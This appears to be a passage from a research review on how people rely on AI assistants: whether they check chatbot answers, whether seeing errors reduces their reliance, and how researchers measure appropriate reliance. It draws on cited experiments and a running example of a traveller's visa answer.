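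Participants hardly ever opened the chatbot's links. These made up 1% of the ordinary pages they visited, or about 20 visits for nearly 1,200 answers. Few people in Li and Aral's experiment seem to have opened links either. People who never open the links don't find out whether the cited pages support the answer, though a new search can be a better check because it may turn up a source the chatbot missed.

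Surveys and behaviour may differ largely because the survey counts people who ever check answers, while browser records can show how many answers they check. Suppose 100 people each ask an assistant 100 questions, and 75 of the people check one answer in ten. A survey would correctly show that 75% check at least sometimes, but only 750 of the 10,000 answers, or 7.5%, would be checked.

People may also overstate how careful they are, because checking sounds responsible. They probably remember checking something important better than the many times they didn't check. This isn't necessarily dishonest or unwise. For example, a traveller might check every answer about her visa and none about restaurants, and say in a survey that she checks when it matters.

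Browser records show that someone opened a page, but not whether they read it or compared it with the answer. They also miss checks made elsewhere, such as a phone call to a consulate, and some of Yazan and colleagues' participants may have used a separate browser window to avoid being tracked. The effort a check takes probably also affects whether people do it, since many people in Liao and Sundar's experiment used an optional verification button.

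### Why searching the web didn't improve accuracy

People who decide to check an answer still have to find the right information. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, the number of ordinary web pages people opened had no detectable relationship with whether they answered correctly. People who consulted other AI tools, including AI search summaries, were more accurate.

The choice of questions probably explains much of the result for web search. The researchers wanted questions that current chatbots sometimes get wrong, and these turned out to be ones on which websites disagree. They used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so someone who searched was likely to find the same mistake.

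In the mirror question, for example, the correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, which passed the test in a 2001 study. A 2006 study of Asian elephants became better known, and several websites wrongly call elephants the first. A participant who got "Asian elephants" from the chatbot, then searched and found a page that agreed, would have had more reason to believe the wrong answer.

Many participants said they looked for agreement between sources, which is sensible if the sources are independent and the reader checks several. But participants had already seen the chatbot's answer, and Yazan and colleagues suggest that many settled for a single source that agreed with it.

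One question may not have had a clear right answer. It asked in what year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The researchers counted 2009, for France, as correct and 2000, for Estonia, as wrong, because Estonia's law guaranteed access without calling it a human right. Participants did worst on this question, and some of them may have checked carefully but interpreted the question differently from the researchers.

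The number of pages someone opens is also an imperfect measure of how well they checked. People may open more pages when the first few disagree, so a high count can indicate a hard question. If so, checking could improve accuracy even if the number of pages opened is unrelated to it.

### Checking one AI with another

Yazan and colleagues suggest that people could use other AI tools to verify a chatbot's answer, though their data only weakly support the idea. It could work because a tool that searches the web can compare several sources much faster than a person can.

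People who used other AI tools more were more accurate than those who used them less, but the same person was no more accurate on questions where they used these tools more than usual. If a second AI tool were correcting mistakes, accuracy should rise on those questions. The people who used several AI tools may instead have been better at this kind of task for other reasons, such as knowing how to phrase a question.

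People who consulted another AI tool were more likely to accept the chatbot's answer when it was right, but they were not significantly more accurate when it was wrong. Consulting another tool may therefore have reduced underreliance but had little effect on overreliance. A likely reason is that different AI tools make some of the same mistakes. Yazan and colleagues note that Google's AI summaries also tended to fail on these questions, sometimes because they drew on the same misleading pages.

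Knowing how AI works seemed to help more. People familiar with terms such as "hallucination" and "prompt" didn't check answers more often, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because they were better at judging what they found.

### Checks that raise confidence without finding the error

In *Blending Queries and Conversations*, 22 participants thought aloud while they answered four yes-or-no health questions using a search engine and a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, which gave no sources. The researchers looked for four kinds of verification in each of the 88 sessions: judging a page by its publisher or date, deciding which of two sources was better, looking for agreement between sources, and comparing a claim with what the person already knew. There was almost no correlation (0.03) between using at least one of these and ending up with the right answer.

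With so few sessions, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.2 and 0.2, so the study can't rule out a modest benefit from checking. One reason checking might not help is that the most common kind by far, used in 43 of the 88 sessions, was judging a page by its publisher or date. This takes little effort and can weed out a bad website, but it doesn't show whether a particular claim is true.

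The pages could also mislead. Three of the four questions were the ones Bink, Risius and colleagues later used, for which search results leaned towards "yes". On whether traction helps lower back pain, 59% of participants had the right answer (no) before they searched and 14% did afterwards. Their average confidence rose from 2.1 to 5.5 out of 7. On the two questions where the right answer was yes, nearly everyone was right after searching. People who look for agreement will find it in both cases, so they can't use agreement alone to tell which answers are right.

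Participants also tended to use both tools on the questions they found hardest, and they verified more when they used both. They were right in 47% of those sessions, compared with 77% of sessions with only the search engine and 76% with only the chatbot. As with the number of pages, people made more effort on questions they were likely to get wrong anyway. This could hide a benefit from checking, so the lower accuracy doesn't mean that using both tools made them worse.

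People who used only the chatbot rarely verified its answers. One participant said that it gave no sources and that he couldn't tell whether its answer was correct, but that he would trust it completely. Participants used one of the four kinds of verification in only one of the 17 chatbot-only sessions. In that session, the participant asked the chatbot which studies supported its claim that antioxidants help with female infertility, and ended up with the right answer. Asking for evidence at least gives the user something to look up, unlike repeating the question.

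## Do users rely less after they have seen mistakes?

If people learned from an assistant's mistakes, mostly beginners would overrely on it. The traveller who missed her flight would look up the processing time next year, and people with years of practice would follow fewer wrong answers than newcomers. If people don't learn from the mistakes, experience alone won't prevent overreliance.

### Abandoning an algorithm or growing complacent

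Older research on much simpler systems supports two opposite predictions. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it is more accurate than they are. In the first of its five experiments, 361 people used application data to predict how well MBA students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each one. Everyone then chose whether their bonuses would depend on the model's next ten forecasts or their own.

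People who had seen the model's results chose it less often, even when they had seen it outperform them. Their confidence in it averaged 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.0 among people who had seen no forecasts. Seeing their own errors, which were usually larger than the model's, didn't significantly lower their confidence in themselves.

The mistakes were easy to notice, because participants saw the correct answer every time and a forecast of a student's exact rank is nearly always slightly wrong. Participants also had to accept or reject the model completely, whereas someone using a chatbot can keep part of an answer. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), the same researchers found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly.

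People may instead stop watching for errors. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people steer and manage fuel in a flight simulator while also monitoring an automatic system that looked for malfunctions. For some, the system caught a constant share of malfunctions, while for others its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system missed far more of its failures than the others did. People detected failures well with either system when monitoring was their only task.

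A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. This may not hold for AI assistants, since monitoring a cockpit is very different from asking a chatbot about visas.

The two predictions are compatible. The forecasters saw every error, while the people in the simulator missed errors because they were busy. Which prediction fits chatbots may therefore depend on whether users find out an answer was wrong.

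### Conversations with an assistant that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this question. In the first, 123 students at a US university answered 30 two-choice questions on science, logic and probability. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer.

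In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time (helpful), twice (mixed) or never (unhelpful). After each conversation, students answered again and then received feedback showing the correct answer. In the fifth, the assistant always disagreed with the student and was right about half the time, regardless of its earlier record. A second experiment repeated this without feedback. A third, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random and had the assistant argue against an answer that the student had got right and felt almost certain about. The table shows how often students switched to the assistant's answer in the last conversation.

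| Last question | Feedback | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Student unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Student sure and right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Student sure and right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

When students got feedback, they relied less on an assistant that had misled them. Four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference to their reliance if they got no feedback. The ten-point gap in the bottom row could easily be due to chance.

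The 61% is higher than the 40% that the researchers would expect from students switching at random. But by the fourth conversation, the unhelpful assistant persuaded only 35% of the students it disagreed with. Its success probably rose in the fifth because students' confidence in their own answers averaged only 21% for that question, compared with 91% for the earlier ones. They also had little to lose by switching. Across all groups, 51% of answers to the last question were right before the conversation and 47% afterwards.

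The mixed assistant is the closest to a real product. When its last answer was false, it persuaded 71% of students, compared with 96% for the helpful assistant, though each figure comes from only about 20 students. Lower reliance doesn't necessarily mean better judgement, because people may also reject more right answers. Checking for this requires other measures, such as signal detection.

Students without feedback resisted some false claims. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them, it persuaded them 48% of the time if its answer was false and 81% if it was true. But resisting false claims didn't make them warier of its later advice. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

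Trust also seems to start high rather than grow with good experiences. In a fourth experiment, which included feedback, adults recruited online talked to either GPT-5 or another participant. When participants and their advisors disagreed in the first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of people and human advisors persuaded 50%. On the last question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% after four right answers and 55% after two right and two wrong. Human advisors persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

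Mistakes therefore reduced the LLM's persuasiveness more than a person's, as research on algorithm aversion would predict. But even with a mixed record, the LLM was about as persuasive as a person who had always been right. The human advisors were ordinary participants arguing for assigned answers, so an expert might have been more persuasive.

### Following an assistant without trusting it

At the end of the first experiment, students rated how likely they would be to follow the assistant's advice in a real situation. The unhelpful assistant averaged 2.5 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for the mixed one and 4.1 for the helpful one. Students gave this rating only once, so it doesn't show whether their willingness to follow the advice fell over time. On average, students who used the unhelpful assistant said they were unlikely to follow its advice, although 61% of them had just done so.

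Timing may explain part of this gap, because students gave the rating after learning the answer to the last question. But the rating also covers the assistant in general, and a student who thinks it is usually wrong may still think its explanation for a particular answer makes sense. In the third experiment, some students saw only a statement of the assistant's answer, with no conversation. Overall, these statements changed 17% of students' final answers, while conversations changed 42%.

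People may also follow an assistant they distrust because they have no better answer of their own. Suppose the traveller thinks an assistant gets processing times right 60% of the time, but her own guess would be right only 20% of the time. Following the assistant is better than guessing, though looking up the time would be better still. This doesn't justify following the unhelpful assistant, because when a question has two possible answers and the assistant keeps giving the wrong one, the other answer is more likely to be right. However, four conversations are little evidence of such a pattern.

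People may not notice gaps in their own checking. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), some participants said they verified LLM output completely, but accepted summaries uncritically.

### Paying less for a tool that makes mistakes

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (April 2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues measured reliance with money instead of ratings. First, 577 US adults watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then saw a summary that included the error rate.

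Next, they bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents each time it succeeded. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that price paid it and used the tool. The best bid was what the chance was worth to the participant, because a higher bid risked overpaying and a lower one risked missing a good deal.

| Errors in ten diagrams | Average bid | Expected reward at the same success rate |
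|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

People bid less after seeing more errors, but the drop was small. If the tool kept the success rate they had seen, its expected reward would be 20 cents lower after five errors than after one, but bids were six cents lower. Participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams, so they may have doubted their own ability as well as the tool's. Some may also have bid low to avoid losing money.

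Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to discourage people more than errors on hard ones, because a tool that fails at something simple seems unpredictable. Average bids were 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. People who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI did bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones, but this result comes from an exploratory analysis. Easy errors also lowered people's ratings of AI's expected usefulness more than hard errors did, so they may have changed beliefs without changing bids much.

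The researchers suggest that people care whether a tool fails where they expect it to and how clearly they can see where it fails. Calculators are nothing like people, but we rely on them because we know what they can do. In the experiment, the diagrams appeared in order of difficulty, so both error patterns were fairly easy to see. The average bid might also hide some learning, because someone who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams could sensibly bid less for those and more for complex ones.

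Other experiments did find that people expect less of an AI after it makes errors that would seem strange in a person. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) asked 911 people to predict how ChatGPT would do on school maths problems. Participants lowered their expectations more after it failed a problem that people find easy than after it failed a hard one, although ChatGPT's performance was unrelated to how hard the problems were for people.

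They also showed about 900 current or expecting parents useless answers from Dewey, a real parenting chatbot. Some of the answers were understandable mistakes and others were odd. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install it is more understandable than advice on baby food. Afterwards, 49% of parents who had seen understandable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who had seen odd ones. Only 3.3% and 1.3% (about 15 and 6 people) went on to use it, so the evidence on actual use is weak. Dewey is usually accurate, so people who avoided it because of an odd mistake may have missed useful advice.

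Even immediate feedback doesn't always correct these expectations. In another experiment, participants chose 60 times whether a human or an AI should solve a maths problem, and saw after each choice whether their pick had succeeded. Humans did better on the easy problems and the AI on the hard ones. At the end, 34% of participants still chose the AI for both easy and hard problems when it had a name and a typing effect, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

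### From one answer to other questions

A user who sees a mistake has to decide which other answers to doubt. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected nearly 19,000 examples of people making this kind of judgment. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed LLM was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate.

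For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. A right answer about a sitcom, for example, gives them little evidence about skill at arithmetic. A model fitted to the responses predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Errors therefore seem to influence people more than right answers do, provided people recognise the errors.

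The inferences people drew would often have been reasonable about a person but were wrong about the LLM. Llama-2 70B solved an economics problem about income and spending but failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of football players swapping positions in one puzzle but not in another with almost the same wording. In both cases, participants who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

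A more capable model can therefore lead to more mistakes. Vafa and colleagues give an example of two models that can both do arithmetic. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Suppose a user has ten questions of each type. She asks the weaker model only the arithmetic questions and gets ten right answers. After seeing the stronger model do multivariable calculus, she asks it all thirty questions, and it gets the ten single-variable ones wrong.

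The researchers also estimated how well eight real models matched people's expectations. GPT-4 did best for users willing to rely on a model they thought was more than 50% likely to be right, but worst for users who required 99%. In the stricter case, however, scores ranged only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for the best model, on a scale from 0 to 1. This small difference is weak evidence that stronger models mislead cautious users more, and all eight models are now old.

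Newer models are still uneven in ability. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a model can answer one prompt correctly and a similar one confidently but wrongly, and how a small change in wording can be enough to cause this. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that LLMs' accuracy varied greatly between tasks that used the same dataset, so subject matter was a poor guide to where they would succeed. In an example from *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), Claude Code, a strong programming assistant, repeatedly failed at a chess endgame task, although it could have used chess software to check its positions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, even developers often find it hard to predict how their models will behave.

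A traveller who discovers that the desk closes at 1 pm, not 5 pm, can't tell from that error, or from a correct visa rule, whether the processing time is right.

### Mistakes that users never learn about

In the experiments with feedback, people learned promptly and reliably whether the answer was right, which rarely happens at home. People usually ask assistants about things they don't know, and the consequences of bad advice on diet or careers may take years to appear. Even then, the cause may be unclear. If the traveller's passport arrives late, she may blame the consulate. In the "I don't know" experiments, people who didn't know that the AI was nearly always wrong kept consulting it.

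Suppose someone asks an assistant 200 questions a month and ten of the answers (5%) contain an error. If she discovers only one of them, the error rate she observes is 0.5%, a tenth of the true rate. As assistants improve, she will see even fewer errors, which may make her less likely to look for them.

Feedback in daily life is also less clear-cut than in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, where students either saw the correct answer or got no feedback. A user might find a website that disagrees with the assistant, or hear a friend's doubts, without knowing who is right. The students earned nothing for accuracy, and their conversations averaged little more than a minute and all took place in one session. The assistant made its errors on the researchers' instructions, and its arguments may have been more or less convincing than those behind ordinary errors.

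Over months of use, people might learn which topics an assistant handles badly, or a long run of good answers might make them complacent. Long-term data from real use are scarce, and *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* calls for studies that follow the same users through repeated use and software updates. A company's usage records can't easily fill this gap, because they usually don't show whether users learned that an answer was wrong. They also include no further data on people who stop using the assistant after a bad mistake, so the remaining users may be more trusting than those who left.

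## How is reliance measured?

To measure reliance, researchers need some idea of what a user would have done without the assistant. For example, a traveller who reads in an assistant's answer that a visa takes three weeks and then posts a standard application may have relied on the answer, or she may have planned to use the standard service all along. Most measures of reliance come from experiments in which an AI recommends a single answer. They are harder to use when the AI makes several claims and only some are wrong.

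### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

Agreement is the simplest measure:

Agreement = final answers that match the AI's ÷ all final answers

Agreement, the share of people whose final answer matches the AI's, can overstate reliance because it includes people who already held that answer. Suppose the AI recommends "yes" on a yes-or-no question and 80 out of 100 people answer "yes". Agreement is 80%, but if 65 of those 80 already thought the answer was "yes", the AI changed only 15 minds. Agreement also tends to rise when the AI gets better, because competent people and a good AI often reach the same answer independently.

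The switch fraction deals with this by using people's initial answers:

Switch fraction = people who change to the AI's answer ÷ people who initially disagreed with it

Here it is 15 out of 35, or 43%. Some researchers divide by all decisions instead, which would give 15%, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that eight reported agreement and eight reported switching. Neither measure shows whether the advice people followed was right.

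For numerical answers, researchers can measure how far people move towards the advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

If the traveller guesses that a visa takes two weeks, reads "six weeks" and settles on five, the weight is (5 − 2) ÷ (6 − 2) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, 1 means she adopted it completely, and a negative weight means she moved away from it.

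The formula doesn't work if the initial estimate equals the advice, and it can give absurd results if the two are close. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had people estimate the number of beans in a jar before and after reading advice from GPT-4o. One person guessed 600, read advice of 544 and changed the estimate to 4,480, which gives a weight of −69.3. The researchers left out weights above 5 or below −5.

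The measured rate of reliance also depends on how far people must move towards the advice for it to count. In one study, people relied on the advice in 79.7% of cases if any noticeable movement counted, 60.7% if they had to move more than halfway, and 32.7% if they had to adopt the advice almost completely. The average weight people give to advice can be misleading too, because an average of 0.5 could mean that everyone compromised or that half the people adopted the advice and half ignored it.

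### Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice

Researchers usually measure whether people rely on the right advice by asking each question twice. A participant answers alone, sees the AI's advice and answers again. The researchers keep only the cases in which the first answer conflicted with the advice, since the other cases don't show whether the person relied on it. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this two-stage design.

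Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed scoring these conflicts in two ways. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it is right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI is wrong. Bo and colleagues adapted these scores for LLMs and added a ratio:

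Reliance on right advice = switches to right advice ÷ conflicts in which the LLM was right

Self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice ÷ conflicts in which the LLM was wrong

Appropriate reliance ratio = share of right advice followed ÷ share of wrong advice followed

Suppose an experiment produces 200 conflicts:

| | LLM right | LLM wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Users switched to its answer | 70 | 40 |
| Users kept their own answer | 30 | 60 |
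| Total | 100 | 100 |

Reliance on right advice is 70/100 = 0.70, and self-reliance is 60/100 = 0.60, so the rate of following wrong advice is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. The ratio is 0.70/0.40 = 1.75, which means users followed right advice 1.75 times as often as wrong advice. A ratio of 1 would mean they followed both equally often.

In practice, the ratio can be much closer to 1. Bo and colleagues gave 400 paid participants difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, along with advice that was right half the time. In the group that saw ordinary GPT-4o advice, reliance on right advice was 0.66, self-reliance was 0.44 and the ratio was 1.17. These people followed 56% of the wrong advice, almost as often as they followed the right advice. The researchers used the scores to compare ways of presenting an answer.

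The two papers define self-reliance slightly differently. Each LSAT question had five options, so a participant and the LLM could give different wrong answers. Schemmer and colleagues leave these cases out, but Bo and colleagues count keeping one's own wrong answer as appropriate self-reliance, because switching wouldn't have helped. Suppose users were initially right in 50 of the 100 conflicts above in which the LLM was wrong, and kept 40 of those right answers and 20 of their 50 wrong ones. Self-reliance is then 40/50 = 0.80 by Schemmer and colleagues' definition and (40 + 20)/100 = 0.60 by Bo and colleagues' definition.

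Very different users can also have the same ratio. People who follow 7% of right advice and 4% of wrong advice have a ratio of 1.75 too, although they ignore nearly all of the LLM's advice. If nobody follows any wrong advice, the ratio is undefined.

A single score that combines people's responses to right and wrong advice can hide as much as the ratio does. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. But people rejected wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the explanations didn't help them tell right advice from wrong. If most of the advice is right, following more of it raises the combined score even if people aren't choosing more carefully.

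The separate scores are more informative when one kind of mistake is more dangerous than the other. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) applied them to doctors who used CORA, an AI system that gave citations with its answers. Doctors who were initially wrong ended up right in 65% of cases when they judged that a citation supported CORA's answer, and in 24% when they did not. But when doctors were initially right and thought a citation supported CORA's wrong answer, they gave up the right answer in 15 of 23 cases, which average accuracy alone would not have shown. However, the doctors judged the citations themselves, and those who already found CORA convincing may have been more likely to think a citation supported its answer.

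The two-stage design may also change the behaviour it measures. Someone who has just worked through a question is better prepared to judge an answer than someone who goes straight to a chatbot, so the design probably makes people rely on the chatbot less than they would at home. Bo and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also note that participants could earn a bonus at either stage, so some may have given two different answers to improve their chances.

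### Relying too much or on the wrong answers

A user can follow wrong advice because she follows too much advice overall, or because she follows about the right amount but chooses badly. A warning to be more careful might help in the first case, but in the second she needs a better way to tell which advice is wrong.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these causes by comparing real users with two ideal decision-makers. The first sees the question, the user's initial answer and the AI's answer, and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. The second chooses equally well but has to follow the AI as often as the real users did.

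As an example, suppose each question in the 200 conflicts above has only two possible answers, so whenever the LLM was wrong, the user's own answer was right. Suppose also that the available information always shows which answer is right. Users followed the LLM in 110 of the 200 conflicts, or 55%, and were right in 70 + 60 = 130.

| Decision rule | LLM followed | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep the user's answer | 0% | 100 |
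| Always follow the LLM | 100% | 100 |
| What users did | 55% | 130 |
| Best choices while following 55% | 55% | 190 |
| Best possible choices | 50% | 200 |

Someone who must follow the LLM 110 times can follow all 100 right answers but must also accept ten wrong ones, which leaves 190 right answers. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that anyone could gain from choosing case by case, which is 200 − 100 = 100 answers here:

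Reliance loss = (best possible − best at the users' rate) ÷ possible gain = (200 − 190) ÷ 100 = 0.10

Discrimination loss = (best at the users' rate − actual) ÷ possible gain = (190 − 130) ÷ 100 = 0.60

In this example, users lose six times as much by misjudging when to follow the LLM as they do by following it slightly too often. Persuading them to follow it 50% of the time would achieve little unless they also got better at telling good advice from bad.

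Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an LSAT experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues. Bansal's team had suggested that explanations of the AI's advice failed to help because they made people overrely on it. People did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but nearly all of the loss in performance came from choosing the wrong questions on which to follow it.

The size of the discrimination loss depends on how well an ideal decision-maker could have chosen, which is hard to know because users usually can't tell for certain from the screen which advice is wrong. In the main analysis, the researchers assumed the ideal decision-maker could have predicted the observed results, which overstates how well anyone could do. They also made a more cautious estimate based on groups of similar cases and reached the same conclusions.

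The framework can weight decisions by their consequences, so one that makes the traveller miss her flight can count for more than one that wastes a small fee. Guo and colleagues also define overreliance differently, as following the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would. Someone who follows a nearly perfect AI on the one occasion when it is wrong is therefore not overrelying by their definition, but would be if overreliance meant acting on wrong output.

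### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory makes a similar distinction without needing an ideal decision-maker. Psychologists use it to study tasks such as hearing a faint sound in noise. A listener can be good at telling sound from silence, or can simply say "I heard it" more readily. For AI advice, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) defines the hit rate as the chance of accepting right advice and the false alarm rate as the chance of accepting wrong advice. Two scores follow from them:

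Sensitivity (d′) = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Bias (c) = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A sensitivity of 0 means users can't tell right advice from wrong. A negative bias means they tend to accept advice, and a positive bias means they tend to reject it.

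In the running example, the hit rate is 70% and the false alarm rate is 40%. Sensitivity is therefore 0.52 − (−0.25), or about 0.78 when calculated from unrounded values, and bias is −0.14. Here are the scores for those users and two other groups.

| Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Ratio | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 1.75 | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| 47% | 20% | 2.35 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
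| 7% | 4% | 1.75 | 0.27 | 1.61 |

People who follow 47% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice have a much higher ratio than the original users because they are more cautious. They are no better at telling right advice from wrong. A product change that raises the ratio may therefore have made people more cautious without improving their judgement.

If someone follows right advice ten times out of ten, the hit rate is 100% and z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, used a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of attempts. Ten out of ten then becomes 10.5/11, or 95%. The usual formulas for these scores also assume that right and wrong advice produce bell curves of equal width, and they don't account for how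 serious each mistake is.

*Beyond AI advice* also estimated the rates for experiments in which participants gave no initial answer, by comparing people who saw advice with a control group who didn't. If 50% of the control group answer correctly and 65% of people given correct advice do, the advice produced 15 points of a possible 50-point gain, so the hit rate is 30%. With this method, people don't have to answer before they see the advice, but it can't show which individuals changed their minds.

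### Why partly wrong answers don't fit

All of these measures require advice that is either right or wrong and that a user either follows or doesn't. The visa answer, however, contains six claims. If the traveller believes the claim about courier delivery but looks up the processing time, neither "followed" nor "didn't follow" describes what she did. She also probably had no initial opinion about the courier, so a researcher can't measure whether she switched.

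Ibrahim and colleagues point out that an LLM may not recommend anything. Asked to choose between two options, it might give arguments for both. A user could accept its argument for one option and still choose the other, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as reliance. The user's question may also have no right answer, as when they ask for advice about a relationship.

Reliance is also harder to measure in long conversations. The traveller might ask about visas, mention her budget, and then ask which service to choose. By then, the assistant's earlier answers have influenced what she asks, so researchers have no judgment from before that influence to compare with her decision. An early suggestion may affect how she sees the problem even if it doesn't appear in her final plan.

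The result also depends on whether researchers count whole answers, paragraphs or single claims. *Is That Clear?* (2026) collected 540 judgements of LLM responses, 360 of which contained a planted violation of one of the user's requirements. Each response had three paragraphs, and participants could accept it unchanged or select paragraphs for revision. A participant who selects one paragraph for revision scores 0 if agreement is measured for the whole response, but 2/3 if it is measured by paragraph.

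Participants may have selected the paragraph containing the planted violation because they disliked its tone, so even the paragraph score doesn't show whether they found the violation. The researchers therefore also checked whether participants described the violation in their revision requests, and asked them afterwards whether they had noticed it.

### Edits, meaning and outcomes

For open-ended tasks, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest comparing the user's final text with the AI's output. One way to do this is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. Dividing this number by the length of the longer text gives a score from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

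Edit distance measures how much of an answer's wording a user changed, but not whether the user corrected its errors. If a traveller copies a 60-word answer into her notes and changes "three weeks" to "six weeks", the edit distance is one word in 60, or less than 2%, although she has fixed the error that would have made her miss her flight. If she rewrites the whole answer in her own words but keeps "three weeks", the edit distance is large even though the error remains.

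Semantic similarity avoids some of this by comparing meaning. A language model turns each sentence or paragraph into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Her rewritten notes would score as close to the original. But "processing takes three weeks" and "processing takes six weeks" would probably get similar lists too, because they differ in only one detail.

Ibrahim and colleagues also recommend measuring outcomes, such as whether the user achieved her goal. By their definition, she relies appropriately if she uses the LLM and gets the result she wanted, overrelies if she uses it and doesn't, and underrelies if she fails without it but would have succeeded with it. This measure is useful when an answer has no clear right or wrong, but a user can also get the result she wanted by luck. The traveller who believed the wrong figure would count as relying appropriately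 if the consulate happened to be quiet and returned the passport in three weeks.

The researcher may also have to wait for the outcome. She can score a quiz answer immediately, but she won't know for several weeks whether the traveller's visa arrived in time. By then, other things, such as a postal strike, may have affected the result.

Researchers have also proposed tracking users' behavior throughout a conversation. They could record how much users adopt after each reply, or whether users open sources and ask follow-up questions. Such records help explain a user's decision, but researchers must still measure the decision itself, because someone can open a source and still believe the wrong claim.

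### Counting the claims a traveller adopts

The best way to measure reliance on a partly wrong answer is to record which claims the user adopts. For example, if the traveller reads the version of the visa answer with the wrong processing time, a researcher would compare each claim in it with what she does next.

| Claim | Right? | What she does | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trip requires a visa | Yes | Applies for one | Yes |
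| The consulate keeps the passport | Yes | Plans no other trips abroad | Yes |
| **Standard processing takes three weeks** | **No** | **Chooses the standard service** | **Yes** |
| Express takes one week, for a fee | Yes | Decides not to pay | Doesn't need it |
| A courier returns the passport | Yes | Arranges to be at home | Yes |
| The enquiry desk closes at 1 pm | Yes | Never visits | Doesn't need it |

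Suppose a user adopts four claims from an assistant's answer, three right and one wrong, and the wrong one is decisive. An overall score of 75% doesn't show this. Researchers should therefore report adoption of right and wrong claims separately, and show whether each wrong claim was decisive or incidental. In this example, the user adopted all three right claims she thought she needed, and the only wrong one.

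The claims also depend on each other. If standard processing did take three weeks, she wouldn't need express processing, so counting her decision not to pay for it as underreliance would penalize her twice for believing one wrong figure.

Adoption has the same weakness as agreement, because the traveller may already have known that she needed a visa. Asking what she believes about each claim beforehand would help, but it might draw her attention to the processing time. Researchers can instead show different versions of the answer to different people, which doesn't require knowing what any individual thought beforehand. If 60 of 100 travellers choose standard processing after reading "three weeks" and 10 of 100 do so after reading "six weeks", the wrong figure changed about 50 decisions.

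### Hallucinated text in employees' replies

Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, measured how often AI text ended up in people's writing. They asked 34 employees of their own company to answer colleagues' questions about topics like maternity leave and holidays. For each of eight questions, employees had a company document averaging about 555 words and a suggested reply from either Flan-T5-XXL, an older language model, or a version of it adapted for this kind of task.

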